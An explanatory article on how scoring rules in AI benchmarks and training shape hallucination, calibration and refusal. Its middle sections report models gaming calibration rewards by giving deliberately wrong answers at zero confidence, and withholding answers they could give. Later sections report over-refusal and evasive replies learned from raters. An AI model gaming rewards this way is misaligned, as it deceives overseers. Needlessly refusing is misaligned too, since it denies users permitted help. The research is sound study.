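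A model can't adjust to a penalty that only the grader knows about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the question. For a penalty of 1, the rubric lists the points for right and wrong answers and adds "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct".

In the terms Murphy and Daan introduced for weather forecasts, the second part of this note is a directive, and the score is consistent with it because 50% is the best threshold for a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues don't cite the weather work on directives, so researchers in the two fields seem to have reached the same idea separately.

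OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't specify how confident a model must be before answering. Any penalty above 0 for wrong answers fits it, so a model could follow it by answering at 1% confidence or only at 99%.

Open rubrics make a quiz less realistic, because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess that...". Someone still has to choose the penalty, although testing several values makes any single choice less important.

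### Four models and four penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would make developers more willing to reduce hallucinations. They used a simple technique in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It submits the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

Each cell below shows the average score without and then with this check.

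| | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

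The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would drop the check, even though it reduced wrong answers.

The second column shows that a penalty alone makes the check worthwhile, even when the question doesn't mention it. Mentioning the penalty also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22.

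Stating the rule also made the comparison between models fairer. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on ordinary accuracy, but it had abstained on about a third of the questions. When all the models were given a rule that favored guessing, it was only 3 or 4 points behind.

The third column needs more caution. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Their result that the technique helps at every penalty therefore depends partly on this change. The technique also takes three requests to the model instead of one.

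They also stated penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. The negative scores are a sign of overconfidence, because a model that judged its chances correctly and followed the stated threshold would answer only when it could expect to gain points, and so would not score below 0 on average.

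### A hallucination rate of zero

A developer who cares mainly about false statements might measure those instead, but a model that replies "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score because it makes none.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present a quiz that reports both kinds of score. They work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers in these four groups, the two main measures are

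hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The index is the score with a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100.

The table below compares three of the 2025 models with one that never answers. Asterisks mark values inferred from the published figures, and the last column shows the index with the penalty halved.

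| | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Index with half the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31%* | 49%* | 4.8 | 20* |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* | 14* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22%* | 26% | −6* | 5* |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy of the four, and the model that never answers has the best hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus ranks first on the index, but the model that never answers ranks second, ahead of GPT-5 and the remaining model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, since only three scored above 0.

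Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for each wrong answer. All three models in the table would then score higher than a model that never answered, and the confidence needed to justify answering would fall from 50% to 33%.

Whether fourth place is fair depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model, and the index ranks it correctly. If people can easily check the answers, wrong ones do less harm and the penalty for them is too high.

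The quiz's instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't give the size of the penalty, so the quiz doesn't use an open rubric. The grader's instructions also contain a small loophole. In one of their examples, a reply counts as not attempted even though it says it doesn't know who proposed an idea and then names two people who might have. A model could therefore attach a guess to every "I don't know" without raising its hallucination rate, although it wouldn't earn points for lucky guesses.

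### The quiz in late 2026

Models have since improved a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 67, even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. A model that never answers would still score 0, which is no longer near the top.

Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, 79%. Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate must be about 57%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right. The rate is easy to misread because a model can have a higher rate than another while making fewer false statements. For example, a model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a rate of 50%, while one with 10 right, 18 wrong and 72 abstentions has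 a rate of 20%.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates on the current leaderboard, at 4%, followed by a very small model called LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the leaderboard before the revision, listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest at 1%, with the next model at 12%. Jackson and colleagues had found that smaller models tend to know fewer of the answers, so MiniCPM5-1B probably got its low rate by declining nearly every question. A large model can also get a low rate by abstaining at the right times, and only the accuracy or the index can show the difference.

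The size of the penalty still matters for the best models. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same answers but lost 9 points for each wrong one instead of 1, its index would be about 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. Never answering scores 0, which is better than Claude Fable 5.2's index once the penalty is above about 6.6. A model that knew about the higher penalty might abstain more often and do better, but the quiz doesn't test that.

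### Training one model to follow any threshold

Developers can also use these penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This trains the model to answer only when it is more than 50% confident, so someone who needs a 90% threshold would have to train another model.

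A more flexible model would read the threshold in the prompt and adjust to it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* article, had proposed stating such confidence targets. Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) was designed to train a model to follow them. It put a random target p in each prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to p/(1 − p), which makes p the best confidence threshold for answering. But the trained model hallucinated at about the same rate whatever the target. ERT's developers attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once, and other researchers argued that a single model doesn't have the capacity to follow them all.

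He and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the training procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers each question several times. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

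Suppose that four of eight replies are wrong and the other four are abstentions:

| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Result for wrong answers and abstentions | Result without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 | −1 and +1 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 | −1 and +1 | −4.5 and +4.5 |

In any group with only two different rewards, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 after the division. If all the rewards are the same, the group has no effect on training. The size of the penalty can matter only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. In most cases, the division preserved only the order of the rewards, with right answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last, and this order doesn't set a threshold. Doubling the group from 8 replies to 16 didn't fix ERT.

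The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. But questions with high targets can then dominate the training, because the penalty is 9 for a target of 90% and 99 for a target of 99%. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target. This doesn't change the best threshold, because it shrinks gains and losses equally. RLEC raises b gradually from 0 to 1, so that the model gets a strong signal early and more stable training later.

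With b fixed at 0, the model soon learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it never learned to distinguish them. A fixed value of 0.5 also worked and gave slightly better calibration than the gradual increase, but the model took much longer to distinguish the targets and ended up slightly less accurate.

### What RLEC achieved

He and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 30,000 questions and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. ERT and TruthRL hardly responded to the target. On competition mathematics, RLEC responded to changes in the target as small as one percentage point, and did so for targets up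 to 95%, although training had used targets only up to 90%.

Learning to abstain had little effect on the models' accuracy when they had to answer every question. The smaller model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training that rewards only correct answers. The larger one got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%. He and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

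The model followed the targets less well than it distinguished them. An accuracy of 81% is still below the requested 90%, and the shortfall was much larger on fact quizzes. To measure both accuracy and willingness to answer, He and colleagues used a score that gives 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. The larger model's results were:

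| | Ordinary training | RLEC | Never answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight benchmarks, pooled | 0.195 | 0.261 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | −0.198 | −0.015 | 0 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | −0.309 | −0.132 | 0 |

RLEC improved all three scores, but on both fact quizzes the model would still have scored better by never answering. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 21 percentage points on AA-Omniscience and 37 on SimpleQA-Verified.

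Part of the reason is that the model, when it had to answer every question, got only 20% right on the first quiz and 8% on the second. The training questions may also have contributed. Half were mathematics problems, and the other half came with passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. This could train the model to detect missing information in a text, but it gave the model little practice in judging whether it had recalled a fact correctly.

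Allowing longer responses in training and testing raised the larger model's score to 0.003 on AA-Omniscience, just above the score for never answering, and to −0.084 on SimpleQA-Verified.

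## Training on stated confidence: models that answer wrongly on purpose

An "I don't know" shows only that a model's confidence is below some threshold. Developers can instead have the model state its confidence in every answer, such as 70%, and let users decide which answers to trust. Ordinary training doesn't teach this well, because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this reward on questions about short passages of text. It got 63% of the test questions right but nearly always stated a confidence of 90% or more.

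Under a proper score, a model gets the best expected result by stating its true belief, so the obvious remedy is to use such a score as the reward. But if the Brier score is the whole reward, the model's best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence in it.

### A perfect score for a hopeless answer

Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence c. Its reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better:

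right answer: −(1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

The highest possible reward is 0. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and honestly says so, its expected reward is

0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21

If a model answers "banana" with a confidence of 0%, the answer is wrong but the confidence is exactly right, so the reward is 0. Even an honest answer with a 99% chance of being right loses about 0.01 on average, so "banana" scores higher.

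This doesn't happen in weather forecasting. For a true chance p and a stated chance c, the expected Brier penalty is again

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, because nothing the forecaster says changes the chance of rain. A language model also chooses the answer. It may not be able to raise p, but it can always lower p to 0, which removes the second part. A weather forecaster could do the same if allowed to choose the event, for example by forecasting a 0% chance of snow in the Sahara every day.

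### Models that stopped answering

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training leads to this strategy in three small open models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B. Each model gave an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and "Unknown" counted as wrong.

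Two of the four datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. A third, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining facts from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The fourth is a modified HotpotQA in which each question comes with both necessary passages (easy), one (medium) or neither (hard). Qwen 2.5 was trained on all four datasets, Qwen 3 on two and Gemma on one.

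With ordinary training, Qwen 2.5 got between 21% and 95% of answers right, depending on the dataset and difficulty. When the Brier score or the logarithmic score was the only reward for its answers, it never got more than 0.03% right. Gemma got none right, and Qwen 3 got at most 2.5%. By the end of training, Qwen 2.5 was giving replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer 63% of questions correctly. Further training on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect.

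These models are wrong "on purpose" only in the sense that they could have given better answers and the reward favored worse ones.

One fix is to put the model in the position of a weather forecaster, who cannot change the outcome being forecast. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, so that this reward no longer directly trained the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62%, and the expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training.

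### Adding a point for being right

Damani and colleagues got better results by rewarding the whole response and adding 1 point for a right answer:

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

The expected reward is the chance of being right minus the expected Brier penalty:

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, which gives p². This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but an honest attempt now earns more on average if it has any chance of being right.

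The method is called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". On HotpotQA, the model's accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as with ordinary training, and its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. In mathematics, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six datasets unlike its HotpotQA training data, the model's calibration error was still 0.21, though this was lower than the 0.46 from ordinary training.

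Always stating 62% would have given a calibration error at least as low, so the Brier score is more informative. RLCR scored 0.21, better than the 0.24 for a constant 62%, so its stated confidences contained a little information about which answers were correct.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on another set of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, and the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers for which the model stated a confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. These figures compare the model before and after this training, so they don't show how much accuracy ordinary training would have added.

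### What happens if the Brier score counts double

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might give the Brier score twice the weight. The best expected reward then becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a hopeless answer to any question it would probably get wrong. Adding a point for correctness to the logarithmic score has a similar effect below about 65%. The table shows the expected reward for an honest answer under four rewards:

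| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tan and colleagues found the selective failure that this predicts. These are Qwen 2.5's results on the modified HotpotQA:

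| Reward | Right, easy | Right, medium | Right, hard | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44% | 27% | 12% | 0.51 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 0.55 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0001 |

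The Brier score improves as the model gives up on more questions, so a developer who looked only at the last column would choose the model that never answers.

Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss the fault entirely if overall accuracy rises during training. With double weight, it rose from 27.9% before reinforcement learning to 28.6%, even though the model improved only on easy questions and got worse on the others. Ordinary training would have brought it to 42%.

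Giving up is easier to defend on the hard questions, because both passages needed to answer them are missing. A person might reasonably reply "I can't tell from this text". Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say that with full confidence or guess with low confidence. But a model given ordinary training answered 21% of the hard questions and 43% of the medium ones correctly, so the model that gave up was also withholding answers it could have given.

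### Why the failure doesn't always appear

On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 with double weight gave up almost completely, including on easy problems. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, it lost almost no accuracy. Ordinary training had reached about 66% accuracy on those two datasets and 42% on each of the two where the model gave up, which fits the idea that it gives up when its accuracy would be below one half. But accuracy on BigMath's hard problems stayed at 32%, even though giving up would have earned more reward on most of them.

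One reason may be that training can only reinforce replies that a model sometimes gives. Before training, an AI grader judged that Qwen 3 abstained on 13% of the modified HotpotQA questions and 3% of the DeepMath problems. After training with double weight, it abstained on 29% of the HotpotQA questions and less than 1% of the DeepMath problems.

The shape of the reward may also matter. With double weight, the expected reward is lowest at p = 25%. Above that point, a slightly better answer gets a slightly higher reward, although an answer certain to be wrong would get a higher one still if p is below 50%. A model that changes in small steps might therefore keep improving its answers and never learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

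The logarithmic reward gave similarly mixed results. Damani and colleagues built a simple task in which a model sees up to five draws from five options and predicts the next one. The instructions said that it could answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. When the reward was correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model soon gave this answer nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score in place of the logarithmic score, it was right 34% of the time. But on HotpotQA the logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%. The instructions in the simple task mentioned the "−1" answer, which probably made the loophole easier to find.

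### How to check a reward in advance

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this strategy. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Assuming both functions are smooth, two conditions are enough:

1. The reward is proper.
2. At the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

To see why, let V(p) be the expected reward for an honest answer with a chance p of being right:

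V(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

Its slope is

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p)]

The part in brackets is 0 because stating p is the best choice. The slope is therefore f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Under a proper reward, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence. If the gap isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, and a better answer never lowers the expected reward.

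If V falls anywhere, the model can raise its expected score by mixing real answers with nonsense. With double weight, for example, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.12. If it gives its real answer only one time in three and otherwise writes gibberish, its chance of being right falls to 10%, but it can honestly state 10% and its expected score rises to −0.08.

| Reward | Right answer at 0% confidence | Wrong answer at 0% confidence | Safe? |
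| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Yes, but it ignores confidence |
| Brier only | −1 | 0 | No |
| Correctness + Brier | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −1 | 0 | No |
| Correctness + logarithmic | minus infinity | 0 | No |

Correctness plus the Brier score only just passes, and any weight above 1 on the Brier score fails. Damani and colleagues had already shown that no fixed bonus for correctness can make the logarithmic score pass, because its penalty for a right answer at 0% confidence is infinite. A developer can avoid the infinite penalty by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues set theirs at about 0.5% and gave the logarithmic score a weight of 0.19, which satisfies the second condition. On all four datasets, Qwen 2.5's accuracy then stayed close to its accuracy under ordinary training. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill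 had described a similar truncated score in 1966.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to quizzes that penalize wrong answers. Suppose the same question appears in many quizzes, each with a different confidence threshold for answering. A model that states 70% gets the score it would have earned by answering in every quiz with a threshold of 70% or lower and abstaining in the rest. Correctness plus Brier is a weighted average of these quiz scores, with the most weight on low thresholds. Every reward that meets the two conditions is a weighted combination of these quiz scores, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

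### Safe rewards can still discourage effort

A reward can pass the test and still add very little for a small improvement in accuracy. With correctness plus Brier, raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary training. Qwen 3 abstained on 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions before training, 25% after training with this reward, and 6% after ordinary training. The smaller gain in expected reward may explain why training with correctness plus Brier barely reduced abstention.

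Another safe reward gives every quiz threshold equal weight. This roughly halves the incentive on hard questions, so the same rise from 0% to 10% adds only about 0.005. Qwen 2.5 got 26% of DeepMath problems right with this reward, compared with 41% for correctness plus Brier and 42% for ordinary training. This is a clear exception to Tan and colleagues' description of accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to ordinary training.

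Giving the Brier score less weight would strengthen the incentive. With a weight of one half, the expected reward is (p + p²)/2, so a 10% chance of being right earns an expected reward of 0.055 instead of 0.01. However, this would also halve the expected penalty for misstating one's confidence.

### Small models, single answers and imperfect graders

Tan, Damani and their colleagues used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models may be more likely to learn to answer wrongly with zero confidence, but did not test this.

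It can also be hard to tell why a model answers wrongly. Damani and colleagues found that one of their mathematics models, when tested on other subjects, often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then submitted a seemingly random number. They attributed most of these apparently deliberate errors to a habit from training on problems with numerical answers. Telling the model not to submit arbitrary numbers raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

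The two conditions apply to tasks where each response contains one answer that is either right or wrong. They don't cover partial credit or long replies that mix true and false claims.

They also assume that the grader is always right. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, and the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The answer then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 73%, so training teaches the model to state 73%. Better answers still earn more on average, but the stated confidence now predicts the grader's verdict rather than whether the answer is true. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors in mathematics could also make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

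## Safety and truthfulness scores that favour evasive answers

Truthfulness and safety scores can reward evasion in the same way as the hallucination rate, which is zero for a model that never answers.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions on which some people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" always counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues pointed out that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by giving that answer every time, so from the start they also scored whether answers were informative.

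| | True | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
| Best model (the largest GPT-3, with a "helpful" prompt) | 58% | 21% |
| Always "No comment" | 100% | 0% |

Nearly two-thirds of the best model's true answers were uninformative. Different prompts changed how often this model was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. A developer who looked only at the truthfulness score could have thought the model was giving more correct information when it was only evading more questions.

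Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative. They also did worse on a multiple-choice version that left no room for evasion, so evasion by the smaller models doesn't fully explain the difference in truthfulness.

### Raters who rewarded evasion

Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained models to be harmless. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between pairs of replies. Some workers asked for help and picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train the assistant's reward model.

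Many early versions of the model gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" to harmful requests is probably enough for a very good score, and it is easy to learn because the model only has to recognize such requests.

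Workers always picked the worse reply, so their choices showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond thoughtfully, such as by explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training the model on more requests for ordinary help.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced the evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one such request, the assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers made three changes:

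1. A model wrote replies to harmful requests, criticized them using a list of written principles, and revised them. The revised replies, which were rarely evasive, became training examples.
2. An AI model replaced the crowdworkers in judging which of two replies was less harmful.
3. In the final tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

The researchers describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". Under the new instructions, the older kind of assistant's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. Its reward model was trained on the earlier ratings and probably still favored evasion.

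Training an assistant for too long with the new method could also produce stock replies, with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its answers to harmful requests.

### Harmful and harmless requests

We can treat a refusal as a warning and a harmful request as the event:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model refuses | Hit (a) | False alarm (b) |
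| Model answers | Miss (c) | Correct negative (d) |

A model that refuses everything scores 100% on a test that contains only harmful requests, because the test has no harmless requests for it to refuse wrongly. The forecaster's dilemma is the same problem, in which judging forecasts only on disasters that happened rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

A test with only harmless requests has the opposite fault of rewarding a model that answers everything. RefusalBench, from the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), comes close to this. It has 166 prompts that leading models usually refuse, in 32 categories. Answering raises the score in 29 categories, and refusing raises it in the other three, one of which is suicide and self-harm. If the prompts are spread evenly across the categories, a model that answered everything would score about 91 out of 100. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 and OpenAI's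 GPT-5 scored 11.3.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on both safe and unsafe questions. It has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as how to kill a person. Röttger and colleagues compare this approach to checking a classifier for both false positives and false negatives, though they don't use weather terms.

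Meta's Llama 2, with its original built-in instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. For example, it refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Meta removed the instructions after this and other criticism. Without them, the model fully refused 14% of the safe questions. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions and fully or partly refused 8.4% of the safe ones, which gives it a Peirce score of about 0.91.

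### Harder tests and newer results

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated 80,000 new ones for *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five that sound harmful but aren't. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 questions that several leading models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests to identify models that answer everything.

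Among the 32 models Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how readily they refused, and less in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The hard subset overstates how often models refuse harmless questions in general, because it consists of questions that models had refused. Some of these questions may also deserve a refusal. The researchers estimate that less than 2% of the approved questions are harmful, but the share is probably higher among those that several models refused.

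In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers in 21 open models. The table shows OR-Bench results for five of these models. The last column is an adapted Peirce score, the share of harmful requests that got a safe reply minus the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Difference |
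| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.99 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.70 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.48 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Part of the disagreement with Cui and colleagues probably comes from the choice of models, since a few, such as Airavata, did badly on both counts. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless answer to a harmful request as safe, while Cui and colleagues counted only refusals. The results also depend on the grader, since two AI judges largely agreed on which harmless requests a model had refused but often disagreed on which answers were harmful.

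Needless refusals are still common in some newer systems. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input on harmless queries that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Refusals are less frequent in ordinary work, but they can still disrupt it. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), models asked to translate and summarize criminal-law material refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries.

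Even a test that measures both unsafe answers and needless refusals can reward an empty answer, because it may not measure whether the answer is useful. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. A model could therefore do very well by giving a vague, harmless reply to every prompt without explicitly refusing.

### OpenAI's safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain why OpenAI moved away from this approach. They gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the wording sounded malicious.

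The new method scores the reply instead of the decision to refuse:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the reply follows OpenAI's policy, 0 for a serious violation, and somewhere in between for a minor one. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. Here are some invented values for a risky request:

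| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with reasons and safer options | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General overview without dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| More detail, with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal now scores as low as a dangerous answer. But the last row shows that a helpful enough reply with a minor violation can score higher than a completely safe one.

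The reward also determines how much risk of rejection is worth taking. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it as safe and 0 if it doesn't. If the best safe alternative earns 0.6, a full answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of rejection is below 40%. If the only alternative were a curt refusal worth 0.1, that threshold would rise to 90%. The method therefore depends on giving good marks to safe alternatives.

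Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, OpenAI's first model to use safe completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. An AI grader judged whether each reply was safe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and ambiguous requests, and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious requests is large partly because the test gives a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness rating, and safe-completion training rewards adding explanations and alternatives.

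Human reviewers provided a more independent check, because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. They compared replies to 2,000 requests related to illegal behavior. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies to be safe, versus 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

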